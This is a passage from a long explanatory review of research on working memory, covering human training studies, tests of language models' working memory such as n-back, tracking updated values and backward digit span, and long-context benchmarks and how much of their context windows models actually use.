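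In every case the main comparison was with people who had stayed at home between tests. Those who had trained for weeks had more reason to expect an improvement and to try harder for one. A follow-up by Jaeggi's group in 2010 had larger samples but the same kind of control group. It found a big gain on Raven's, but on the other matrix test the dual n-back group did not gain significantly more than the control group.

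Redick and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a better control. They divided young adults into three groups, of which one practiced the dual n-back, one did no training, and one practiced visual search. In the search task, people looked for an F among Es and Ts and said which way it faced. Like the n-back, the task got harder as they improved, but earlier studies with more than 500 people had found that performance on such tasks does not depend on working memory capacity. The two training groups completed 20 sessions each. Nobody was told to expect an improvement. Everyone was tested before, during and after training on 17 tasks, eight of which measured fluid intelligence.

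Both training groups got much better at the task they practiced, but neither improved more than the control group on anything else. In the n-back group, average scores fell on six of the eight intelligence tests. Two similar experiments also found no wider benefit. In *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016), 57 people aged 30 to 60 trained for five weeks on either the dual n-back or a test of speed, with no detectable benefit to memory or reasoning. The participants in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* did not improve at reasoning either, even though their n-back scores before training correlated strongly with fluid intelligence.

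These experiments are small, so each is weak evidence. If training raised working memory capacity by 0.3 standard deviations, and the .72 correlation that Robison and colleagues found were entirely causal, reasoning should improve by 0.3 × 0.72, or about 0.22 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 340 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement, but Redick and colleagues had 73 people across three groups.

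Meta-analyses can do better by combining many small studies, but they have disagreed. Jacky Au and colleagues (2015) pooled 20 studies of n-back training and estimated a gain in fluid intelligence of 0.24 standard deviations, almost exactly what the calculation above predicts. Their pool included studies like Jaeggi's, in which the control group did nothing. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) pooled 87 studies of a wider range of training programs. According to Hagemann and colleagues' summary of that analysis, people who trained their memory outperformed active control groups by 0.8 standard deviations on tasks much like the ones they had practiced, and by 0.3 on other working memory tests. On reasoning, reading and arithmetic, the average benefit was less than 0.1.

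The comparison with active control groups is fairer, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. It is evidence against the idea that capacity accounts for most of the correlation with reasoning, but only if the training increased capacity. People can also improve on a memory test by learning tricks, such as grouping digits into familiar dates. A trick for digits doesn't help them remember squares on a grid or solve matrix problems. If most of the improvement came from such tricks, we would expect a sharp decline like the one from 0.8 to 0.3.

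Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues, in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, came closest to separating the two explanations. They had students practice complex span tasks and then tested them on similar tasks with different materials. The students improved on these too, so they had learned more than a trick for one kind of item. According to Georgia Tech, where the study took place, students who had trained on other tasks did not improve in this way, and no group got better at any of three tests of fluid intelligence. This is the best evidence that capacity can increase somewhat without reasoning improving. Still, the new tasks had the same structure as the old ones, so the students may have learned how to deal with interruptions without being able to hold any more in mind.

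The training experiments have therefore mostly failed to give people clearly larger working memories, which they needed to do before they could test the effect on reasoning. Weeks of practice don't seem to be an easy way to raise intelligence, but nobody has shown that doubling working memory capacity would be useless.

### Guessing games, chess and lies

Unlike a matrix problem, the guessing game economists use to study strategic thinking involves opponents. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is about 33. If the others all reason this way and choose 33, the best choice is 22, and if they anticipate that and choose 22, it is about 15. Repeating this reasoning brings the best choice down to 0.

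Each step of reasoning requires little more than remembering the previous answer, and players who reason too far lose. In Rosemarie Nagel's experiments (1995), the average first choice was about 37, which made 24 or 25 the winning number. Someone who reasoned ten steps would have chosen 1 and lost to someone who stopped after two. Players do best by reasoning exactly one step further than everyone else. Judging how far others will reason takes experience with people, which a larger working memory doesn't provide.

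Sarah Allred, Sean Duffy and John Smith (2016), in *Cognitive load and strategic sophistication*, had people play several games of this general kind while remembering either a difficult number or an easy one. The difficult number made people less able to calculate the best move, but it also seemed to change how they thought they compared with the other players, which could push their choices the other way. These were one-off games, so they did not test memory of an opponent's earlier moves, which matters in repeated social dilemmas.

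Chess skill is positively but weakly correlated with memory. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Alexander Burgoyne, Giovanni Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with about 1,800 participants. Chess skill correlated with short-term memory at .25 and with fluid reasoning at .24, so each accounted for about 6 percent of the variance in skill. The correlation with fluid reasoning was .32 among young players and .11 among adults.

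One likely reason for the difference is that experienced players rely on knowledge, which lets them treat several pieces as a single chunk. The players with the weakest reasoning may also have given up before adulthood, which would leave smaller differences in reasoning to measure among adults. Either way, the people with the best memories are often not the best players, even though the game seems to consist of holding moves in one's head.

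Lying seems to take extra mental effort. In *Lying takes time*, Kristina Suchotzki and colleagues (2017) combined 114 studies and found that people took about one standard deviation longer to lie than to tell the truth. In *Liar, liar, working memory on fire*, Tracy Alloway and colleagues (2015) linked lying to memory more directly. They gave 137 children aged six and seven a chance to peek at the answer to a quiz question, then asked whether they had peeked. Among the children who lied, those who kept up the lie in follow-up questions did better on tests of verbal working memory than those who gave themselves away, but not on tests of memory for positions. This is a correlation, and the better liars may have had other advantages too.

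Aldert Vrij and colleagues (2008), in *Increasing cognitive load to facilitate lie detection*, came closer to a causal test with a real opponent. They had 80 mock suspects either lie or tell the truth about a staged event, and asked some of them to tell their story in reverse order. Police officers who watched recordings of the interviews were better at spotting the liars in the reverse-order interviews. So making the task more demanding can make a liar easier to catch. This doesn't show that spare working memory would make a liar more convincing in an ordinary interview, and none of the suspects had to keep a story straight for weeks with several listeners.

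## Measuring working memory in a language model

Researchers can edit a language model's internal activity and rerun the same test, whereas no one has found a way to change a person's working memory and nothing else. To study working memory this way, they first have to decide what counts as working memory in a model, and the context window is a poor candidate.

### Why a context window is not working memory

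A person who hears a list of letters has to remember it once the sounds are gone, but a language model still has the whole list in its input at every step. Most current models are transformers, networks that use earlier text through a mechanism called attention. As Gong (2026) explains in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, the network gives each earlier position a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of what those positions contain. If only two positions matter, scores of 2 and 1 give them weights of 73 and 27 percent. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights.

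A short test stays entirely within a model's context window, so forgetting cannot explain the model's errors. Any limit must arise when the model selects and uses items. In psychologists' terms, the window provides maintenance, so only manipulation remains to be measured.

While a model works, information can be in its input, its chain of thought, its external notes or its activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes from the text, layer by layer, and they are the closest thing to a thought held in mind. A model that writes out the last three letters before each answer does some of the work in text instead of in its activations.

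Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that tests like the n-back often do not distinguish between working memory and retrieval from the context window. When they asked 17 models to think of a number without writing it down, most later gave answers inconsistent with having chosen one.

### The n-back test

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT the n-back task one letter at a time. Its performance fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and they concluded that its capacity limit was about three, similar to a person's. GPT-4 did far better, but they stopped at 3-back because testing it was expensive.

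A low score could also mean that the model misunderstood the task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) checked this by having models name the earlier letter as well as judge whether the current one matched it. Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter every time in the 1-back task but only 9 percent of the time in the 2-back task. Nearly all its 2-back answers would have been correct in the 1-back task. If a person answered this way, we would conclude that they had misunderstood the instructions, not that they had a poor memory.

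GPT-3.5, the version of ChatGPT in the 2023 study, named the right letter 51 percent of the time at 2-back. Models that scored near this level tended to start on the right task and drift to an easier one. In Gemma 2 27B, 1-back answers overtook 2-back answers about halfway through the 24 letters. When Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back answers into Gemma's history, it became more likely to keep giving them.

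The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99 percent of the time at 2-back and 93 percent at 3-back. At 10-back its accuracy was 57 percent, or 72 percent after it was given solved examples of increasing difficulty. So the limit of three was specific to one model and resulted partly from misunderstanding the task. But even a model that understood the task got worse as n rose, so misunderstanding does not explain the whole decline. Naming the letter also gave the models a short chain of thought, which may have helped them.

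Gong's 2026 study used a version of the test that avoids most of these problems. Each prompt begins with an instruction and three solved sequences, followed by 24 new letters. The prompt also shows the correct answers to all earlier letters, so a model never builds on its own mistakes. Gong tested 15 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The rule that best fitted a model's answers differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at 4-back or higher.

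The study scores performance by sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well a model tells matches from non-matches. Plain accuracy can mislead. A third of the letters in Hu and Lewis's sequences were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would be right two-thirds of the time. To calculate d′, one needs the hit rate, which is the share of real matches that the model reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches. Then

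$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For 50 percent z is 0, for 90 percent it is 1.28, and for 10 percent it is −1.28. A model with 90 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms therefore has a d′ of 2.56. A model that reports a match equally often whether or not there is one scores 0.

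The median d′ of the 15 models fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. For a model that makes misses and false alarms at equal rates, the drop from 1-back to 6-back is from about 90 percent correct to about 60 percent. Bigger models did better, but not in proportion to their size. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its d′ was 4.28 rather than 2.58 at 1-back and 1.15 rather than 0.52 at 6-back. The elasticity of d′ with respect to parameter count was therefore about 0.15 at 1-back and 0.24 at 6-back.

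False alarms were concentrated on lures, which are letters that repeat an earlier one at the wrong distance. In a 2-back test with the letters R, T, K, R, the last R is a lure because the first R is three positions back. At 2-back, the typical model reported a match for 79 percent of lures that were off by one position and 4 percent of other non-matches. People also mistake lures for matches.

### Finding the right letter and still getting it wrong

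A model might make errors on lures because it attends to the wrong letter, or because it attends to the right one but information about other recent letters also affects its decision. Gong looked inside the networks to tell these two causes apart.

When a model missed a real match, its five most important attention heads usually gave the target at least as much weight as neighboring items. They favored a neighbor in only 16 percent of misses at 2-back, 7 percent at 3-back and 8 percent at 4-back. But in more than 90 percent of false alarms on lures, a neighboring item, typically the lure, received more weight than the target. We would expect this if the heads search for the current letter, since on those trials the letter is at the lure. To reject the lure, the model has to use how far back the letter was.

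The activations do contain that information. Gong trained a simple classifier to tell matches from lures using the activations. Given a random match and a random lure at 2-back, the classifier almost always ranked the match above the lure. Ranking them by how strongly the model favored answering "match" was correct only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But information can be present in the activations without affecting the answer, so Gong also edited the activations to see what changed.

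Gong sharpened attention by multiplying the attention scores in the three most important heads. For example, multiplying scores of 2 and 1 by 1.5 gives 3 and 1.5, which raises the larger weight from 73 to 82 percent. If the models fail because their attention is too spread out, sharpening it should help.

To blur the competing letters, Gong averaged the activations for each of the 20 letters in the test. The differences between these averages show which part of the activations encodes a letter's identity. At each step, Gong then halved that part in every layer of the network for every earlier item except the target. This left the positions of the other items intact but made it less clear which letters they were.

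| Change to the network | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen attention in the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Blur every earlier letter except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the activations of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter instead | −1.54 |
| Disable the ten most important heads | −0.93 |

Blurring helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and n. It cut the typical false-alarm rate from 23 to 9 percent and barely changed the hit rate, which went from 81 to 83 percent. By the formula above, these changes raise d′ from about 1.6 to 2.3. In the largest model, blurring raised d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, well above the model's unaided 2-back score of 2.42.

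The comparison slightly favors blurring. Gong had to know which letter was the target to spare it from blurring, so this method did part of the model's selecting for it, while sharpening did not. Blurring also acted on the whole network, and sharpening on only three heads. But when Gong changed the sharpness of every head at once, sharper attention gave the best result in only 2 of 30 cases, and more diffuse attention did so in 19. Poorly focused attention is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

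This resembles the disengagement account of human reasoning, and it is another reason to doubt that more storage would help by itself.

However, the limit does not seem to be built into transformers. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) also traced the errors to interference, and showed that a transformer with only two layers can learn such tasks perfectly. Gong's two-layer networks, trained only on the n-back, did about equally well at every n. Models trained on ordinary text apparently have not learned to keep the items apart, but different training might teach them to.

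### Keeping track of the latest value

A negotiator has to remember the other side's latest offer and not confuse it with an earlier one. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tests models on a simple version of this problem. A model reads a list in which each key appears several times with a new value, and then reports the latest value of each key. For example, if the list is "visual art: Braque; tools: plunger; visual art: Pollock; tools: ruler; visual art: seascape; tools: hammer", the right answers are seascape and hammer.

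The full test had 46 keys and gave each one between 3 and 400 values. With 400 values per key, the list has 18,400 entries, of which 18,354 are out of date. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values per key, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. A model that fell from 100 percent at 3 values to zero at 400 would lose about 14 points per doubling. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same key, although with the longest lists models also gave values that had never been in the list.

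More updates also make the input longer, and models often do worse on long inputs anyway. So Wang and Sun ran another experiment in which the list stayed the same length and only the number of keys to report changed. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right when it had to report two keys but less than 5 percent right when it had to report all 46, so length alone can't explain the drop.

Wang and Sun then asked which models resist interference best. They measured resistance by the area under each model's accuracy curve and used a regression to test whether size and window length predicted it across 30 models. A factor's t value is its estimated effect divided by the standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 usually count as significant. Size was a significant predictor (t = 3.03, p = .005), but window length was not (t = −0.144, p = .886). Together, the two factors explained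 26.1 percent of the variation in resistance.

This is evidence against the first condition of the claim about AI, that more nominal memory means more usable memory. The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because about two-thirds of the models without a chain of thought had windows of almost the same length, between 128,000 and 131,000 tokens. With so little variation, an effect of window length would be hard to detect.

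Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, gave a similar test to 39 models and also found that window length made no difference. Unlike Wang and Sun, they found that model size had no significant effect on recalling the latest value. But this is only a weak reason to doubt that size helps, because they had to estimate the sizes of closed models and implausibly listed GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano all at 2.5 trillion parameters.

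The models they tested also differed widely. After 300 updates, the average model got about 2 percent of the latest values right, while Claude 4.5 Opus got 71.7 percent. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers), was among the best at recalling the first value of each key and among the worst at recalling the last. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that reasoning strengthens early information at the expense of recent information. But they describe the prompts for the two tasks as identical except for the final question, and the prompt they print opens by telling the model that it will have to recall the initial values. If the prompt for the last-value task kept that opening, a simpler explanation may be that o1 was following it.

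In Wang and Sun's tests, telling a model to forget the old values improved accuracy only slightly, by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and wrong answers began to cluster around the instruction's position. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a question about the current values and a made-up reply, as if that task were finished, and then continuing the list. With this method, Gemini Flash 2.0 did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

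A table with 46 rows would solve the problem, because each new value would overwrite the old one. An agent that can keep such a table, or write a short program to do so, doesn't need to resist interference in its activations. These tests are therefore better evidence about a model working unaided than about an agent with good notes.

### Repeating digits backwards

In a digit span test, people hear a series of digits and repeat them. They can typically repeat about seven in the original order and five in reverse. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models were nearly perfect in the original order but did far worse in reverse.

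de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found a similar gap in six open models. All of them could repeat 50 digits almost without error. With 15 digits in reverse, accuracy ranged from zero for Qwen2-7B to 83 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Even so, most of the models could reverse more digits than a person can.

Interference could explain the gap. A series of 15 digits must contain repeats, so a model looking for the digit that came before a 7 may find several candidates. Practice could also explain it, because text on the internet contains a lot of copying and very little reversal, which gives models far more practice at repeating things in order. If practice is the reason, backward span partly tests an unfamiliar skill, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model will struggle to manipulate information in familiar kinds of problems.

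The six models also beat people on complex span tasks, scoring 92 to 99 percent on operation span against roughly 53 percent for people. But despite their large spans, they did worse than people on tests of cognitive control. In the flanker task, the model has to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for a different response, the models were right 40 to 60 percent of the time, compared with more than 93 percent for people. Card sorting requires working out a hidden rule from feedback and adapting when the rule changes. Healthy adults get about 77 percent right, but none of the six models got more than 32 percent with the same basic instructions.

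### Newer models and reasoning

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and many left out reasoning models. A chain of thought could make a large difference, because it lets a model write down intermediate results and attend to those instead of the cluttered original input.

Early evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. In tests that ended in May 2025, Wang and Sun compared four pairs of models with and without a chain of thought, and only one pair showed an improvement. Some reasoning models wrote so much that they ran out of space before answering. De Langis and colleagues found that reasoning did not reliably improve backward span or reading span, another complex span task. It did raise the accuracy of a version of Llama 3.1 8B on the hard flanker trials from 47 to 91 percent.

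*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested newer systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One of its tasks measures spatial working memory. Tokens are hidden in a set of boxes, and the player opens one box at a time, trying not to reopen boxes already known to be empty. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for avoidable mistakes. The models could see all their previous moves, so they had to use that information but didn't have to remember it.

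Eleven people averaged 0.90 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one, so most of their difficulty was in remembering. The best models matched or beat people on the text versions of the tasks but did much worse with images. GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw only a picture of the boxes and 0.989 when it also had a description in words. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering information, while models have trouble manipulating it. But a model that misread the picture would show the same pattern, and GPT-5's near-perfect score with the description suggests that it could handle the manipulation once it had read the boxes correctly.

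The newer models were also strongest at card sorting, where several reached the human range. The task differed slightly from the one de Langis and colleagues used, but the contrast with their results suggests that a weakness in older models may not be permanent. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus all date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

### What the correlation across models can show

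In the 2026 digit span study, models with a longer backward span did significantly better on two tests of fluid intelligence, Raven's matrices and ARC-AGI-1. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Xiong and colleagues also found that models with a larger working memory capacity did better on standard benchmarks. These results resemble the correlation between working memory and reasoning in people, but they don't establish that better working memory makes a model reason better.

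The correlation between backward span and Raven's matrices across models is weaker evidence of cause than the human correlation. A stronger model usually has more parameters, more training data and better training methods, and any of these could improve both scores. Across the six models that de Langis and colleagues tested, size correlated with average span at .82. Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single general factor, meaning that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Backward span would probably correlate with Raven's matrices even if neither ability affected the other.

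The samples are also much smaller than those in the human studies. With 15 models, a correlation of .70 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about .29 to .89. Even this wide interval assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same company often share data and methods.

Researchers could do better by comparing versions of the same model. They could train one version on n-back tasks until it handled interference well, give another the same amount of unrelated training, and test both on matrix problems. This would resemble the training experiments on people, except that Gong's methods offer a way to check whether the training had increased capacity. If blurring the competing letters no longer improved the trained version's score, the training would have removed much of the interference, and any gain in reasoning would be easier to interpret.

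## Measuring how much of a long context a model uses

An n-back or digit span test takes up a tiny part of a model's context window. Long-context tests instead measure whether a model that accepts a million tokens can make good use of most of them. They help test the first condition of the claim about AI, that more nominal memory brings more usable memory.

### How windows have grown

| Release | Model | Context window (tokens) |
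|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,000 (32,000 in a second version) |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1 million |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1 million |

The figures up to 2025 come from a data set by the research group Epoch AI. In June 2025, Epoch estimated that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold.

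That growth has not continued. The leading models have settled at about a million tokens, whereas 30-fold annual growth from Llama 4 Scout's ten million would have led to more than a billion by September 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model to reach a million, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page list the same limit. aicentral's *The million token models* points out that window size no longer distinguishes the leading models from one another.

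One likely reason is that longer contexts require much more computation. In standard attention, the network compares every token with every earlier one, so ten times as many tokens means about a hundred times as many comparisons. Developers have also found ways to work past the limit, such as compaction, in which a model replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for its coding agent, Codex, to preserve and retrieve information when the context window fills.

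A million tokens can hold several books' worth of text, but Epoch AI calculates that they can hold only half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Ten million would hold about six hours. An agent that has to watch a screen for a week would therefore fill any current window many times over.

### What the tests can show

The simplest long-context test plants one fact, the needle, in a long unrelated text, the haystack. *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, by the blogger nrehiew, gives an example in which the haystack is a set of essays about start-ups and the needle is a sentence that gives the "special magic number" for XXX. The question uses the same words as the needle, so the model only has to find a match. A perfect score shows that the model can retrieve information from any part of its context window, but not that it understands the text.

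A harder version called NoLiMa removes the shared wording. The text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, so the test measures knowledge as well as retrieval.

Multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR, tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. The model reads a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times, then has to repeat one particular reply, such as the second poem about tapirs. That reply has one competitor in the two-needle version of the test and seven in the eight-needle version. MRCR is related to Wang and Sun's test of interference, which used lists of changing values, but its passages are longer.

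GraphWalks tests how well a model can follow a long list of links between nodes with random-looking names. In the "parents" task, the model finds every node that links to a given one. In the breadth-first search task, it finds every node exactly a certain number of steps from a starting node. If A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E, then the nodes two steps from A are D and E. The parents task needs only one pass through the list. Breadth-first search is more like planning, because the model can't start the second step until it has the results of the first.

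Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) criticizes GraphWalks because a longer input also contains a bigger graph. A lower score could therefore result from the length or from the harder problem.

Other tests require a model to use evidence from the whole text. In Oolong, by Amanda Bertsch and colleagues (2025), a model might have to classify many short texts and find the most common category. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50 percent on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

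nrehiew built a test in which one of many computer functions contains a subtle bug, so the model has to check them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 remained steady up to the test's maximum of 128,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast, which has a window of two million, remained steady only up to somewhere between 32,000 and 64,000. With just 20 problems at each length, small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

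### How the usable length has grown

Epoch AI combined two tests, two-needle MRCR and Fiction.liveBench (questions about long stories), to estimate how much text models can use well. For each model, it fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the length at which accuracy would be 80 percent. Among the best models, this length rose more than 250-fold in the nine months to June 2025, even faster than context windows grew.

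Epoch AI's estimate of annual growth is rough, with a 90 percent interval from 200-fold to 20,000-fold. The highest single result rose 128-fold, from 6,855 tokens in September 2024 to 876,930 in June 2025, but the second figure is partly an extrapolation because Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens. Two releases of the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, about two weeks apart, had estimated lengths of 122,505 and 13,643 tokens.

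Even with this much noise, the data show that window size is a poor guide to usable length. Llama 4 Scout had a window of ten million tokens, but its accuracy fell to 80 percent at 464 tokens. OpenAI's o3 had a window of 200,000 tokens and stayed above 80 percent up to about 126,000. A chain of thought seems to help more than a larger window. Three Claude models have two entries each in the data. For each model, one entry apparently allowed 8,000 tokens of reasoning, and its usable length is four to five times that of the other entry.

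Since then, models have improved most clearly at telling similar passages apart. In June 2025, even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80 percent on eight-needle MRCR only at 8,000 tokens. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* gives scores at a million tokens that Anthropic published in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.9, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, scored 18.5. All of these models now have successors.

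By September 2026, the weakness had almost disappeared in at least one model. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on OpenAI's eight-needle test on contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent on contexts of 512,000 to a million, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. If the versions of the test are comparable, the context length at which the best model scores 80 percent rose at least thirtyfold in 15 months. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra both have windows of a million tokens, so none of this increase came from a larger window.

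It is harder to say how well the newest Claude models use long inputs, because Anthropic has changed its tests. Its system cards (the reports that accompany new models) for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 in September list only one long-context test, ProgramBench. The model receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model passed 87.6 percent of the hidden checks, and some of its sessions filled the whole million-token window.

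This is closer to real work than repeating a poem, and it shows that a model can work productively through a very long session. But the score combines sessions of all lengths, so it does not measure how much accuracy the model loses as its context window fills.

### Changing only the length

Most long-context tests add distracting material as they add length. Du, Tian and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of distraction in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They took short problems that models can usually solve and inserted unrelated essays between the necessary information, at the start of the input, and the question, at the end.

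In a separate run, Du and colleagues had the models recite the information and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B still recited both correctly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2 percent. They report losses of 13.9 to 85 percent, although some of their results fall outside that range.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain almost nothing that could distract a model. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy still fell by 48 points on a task that required only adding three numbers from a list of 50. To test whether the distance between the information and the question was the problem, they moved the spaces to the beginning so that the information came right before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points.

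Their last control was masking, which stops the model from attending to the filler. The model then works with the same words as in the short problem, and the only difference is that the position numbers put the information and the question 30,000 tokens apart.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, short | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
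| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Du and colleagues link these losses to a bias that models acquire in training. Earlier researchers had traced this bias to training data in which related pieces of text are seldom far apart. If this explanation is right, more training on long inputs should help. But masking also creates an input unlike anything in training. Llama lost 50 points on programming with masked tokens and only 19.4 with visible spaces, although masking should have been the easier condition. Masking itself therefore probably caused some of the loss in the table.

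Stronger models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7 points on school mathematics and by about 3 points or less on everything else, while Gemini 2.0 improved by 6.2 points on mathematics. But Claude's score on general knowledge fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent on these four-option questions, so Claude was probably refusing to answer or using the wrong format. That is a real failure, but it is weak evidence about Claude's reasoning. No other score for these three models fell by more than 11 points at any length.

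The experiment also doesn't show whether the models retrieved the information while solving the problems, because the recitation was a separate task. Du and colleagues also had Mistral recite the relevant information and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. At 26,250 tokens, this raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent, which suggests that the models often didn't use the information well. Reasoning models may get some of this benefit without being told to recite, because they can restate the important facts in their chain of thought.

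Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, keeping the question and the passage that answered it the same while adding more text around the passage. Performance fell with length in every experiment, and it fell faster when the passage was less similar in meaning to the question. Chroma works on software that retrieves relevant text for AI systems, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with long context windows, but it published its code so that others can check the results.

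Chroma also planted distractors. One question was about the best writing advice someone had received from a college classmate, and the distractors included advice from a professor and from a high school classmate. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss in accuracy grew with input length. This interaction matters for an agent whose context window contains weeks of similar messages.

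Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra's score on the eight-needle test suggests that a 2026 model would handle Chroma's distractors much better, but it doesn't show whether longer contexts still impair reasoning, which was Du and colleagues' main concern.

### Better prediction and better reasoning

Another way to measure what a model gains from a longer context is to see how well it predicts the next token. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50 percent gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 25 percent gives 1.39. Wenhan Xiong and colleagues at Meta (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, found that the average error follows a power law:

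$$L(c) = \left(\frac{\alpha}{c}\right)^{\beta} + \gamma$$

Here c is the context length, γ is the error that no amount of context removes, and α and β describe how quickly the rest shrinks as c grows. In their models β was about 0.5, so each doubling of the context removed about 30 percent of the error above γ. They tested contexts of up to 32,768 tokens. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) found a similar curve up to about a million tokens for long documents and two million for computer code.

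A smooth curve like this can hide how small the gains are. If α is 18, β is 0.5 and γ is 1.35, the error is 1.397 with 8,192 tokens of context and 1.354 with 1,048,576. With 128 times as much context, the part of the error that context can remove falls by 91 percent, but the total error falls by only 3 percent. The elasticity of the total error with respect to context length is about −0.006.

A model that predicts text better with a longer context may not be reasoning better. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun et al., 2021) found that text more than 2,000 tokens back improved the prediction of only a small set of tokens, such as those the model could copy. For example, when an unusual surname reappears after 50 pages, a model with the earlier page in its context can predict the name much more easily by copying it, without any inference.

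Conversely, to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a model may need to connect clues from the whole book. But the name is only one or a few of 100,000 tokens, so predicting it correctly barely changes the average.

In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Lizhe Fang and colleagues (2024) found that perplexity, a standard measure of average prediction error, was a poor guide to how well models did on long-context benchmarks. When they measured it only on tokens that depend on distant text, its correlation with benchmark scores was −0.96, so lower error went with better performance. The power law for average error therefore can't be used to forecast how planning improves with context.

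### Searching the text instead of reading it all

A model can answer questions about a text without having all of it in its window. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab store the input as data in a programming environment. The model receives the question and writes short programs to search the text, print parts of it or cut it into pieces. It can also give a piece to a fresh copy of a language model, which works in its own window and returns an answer.

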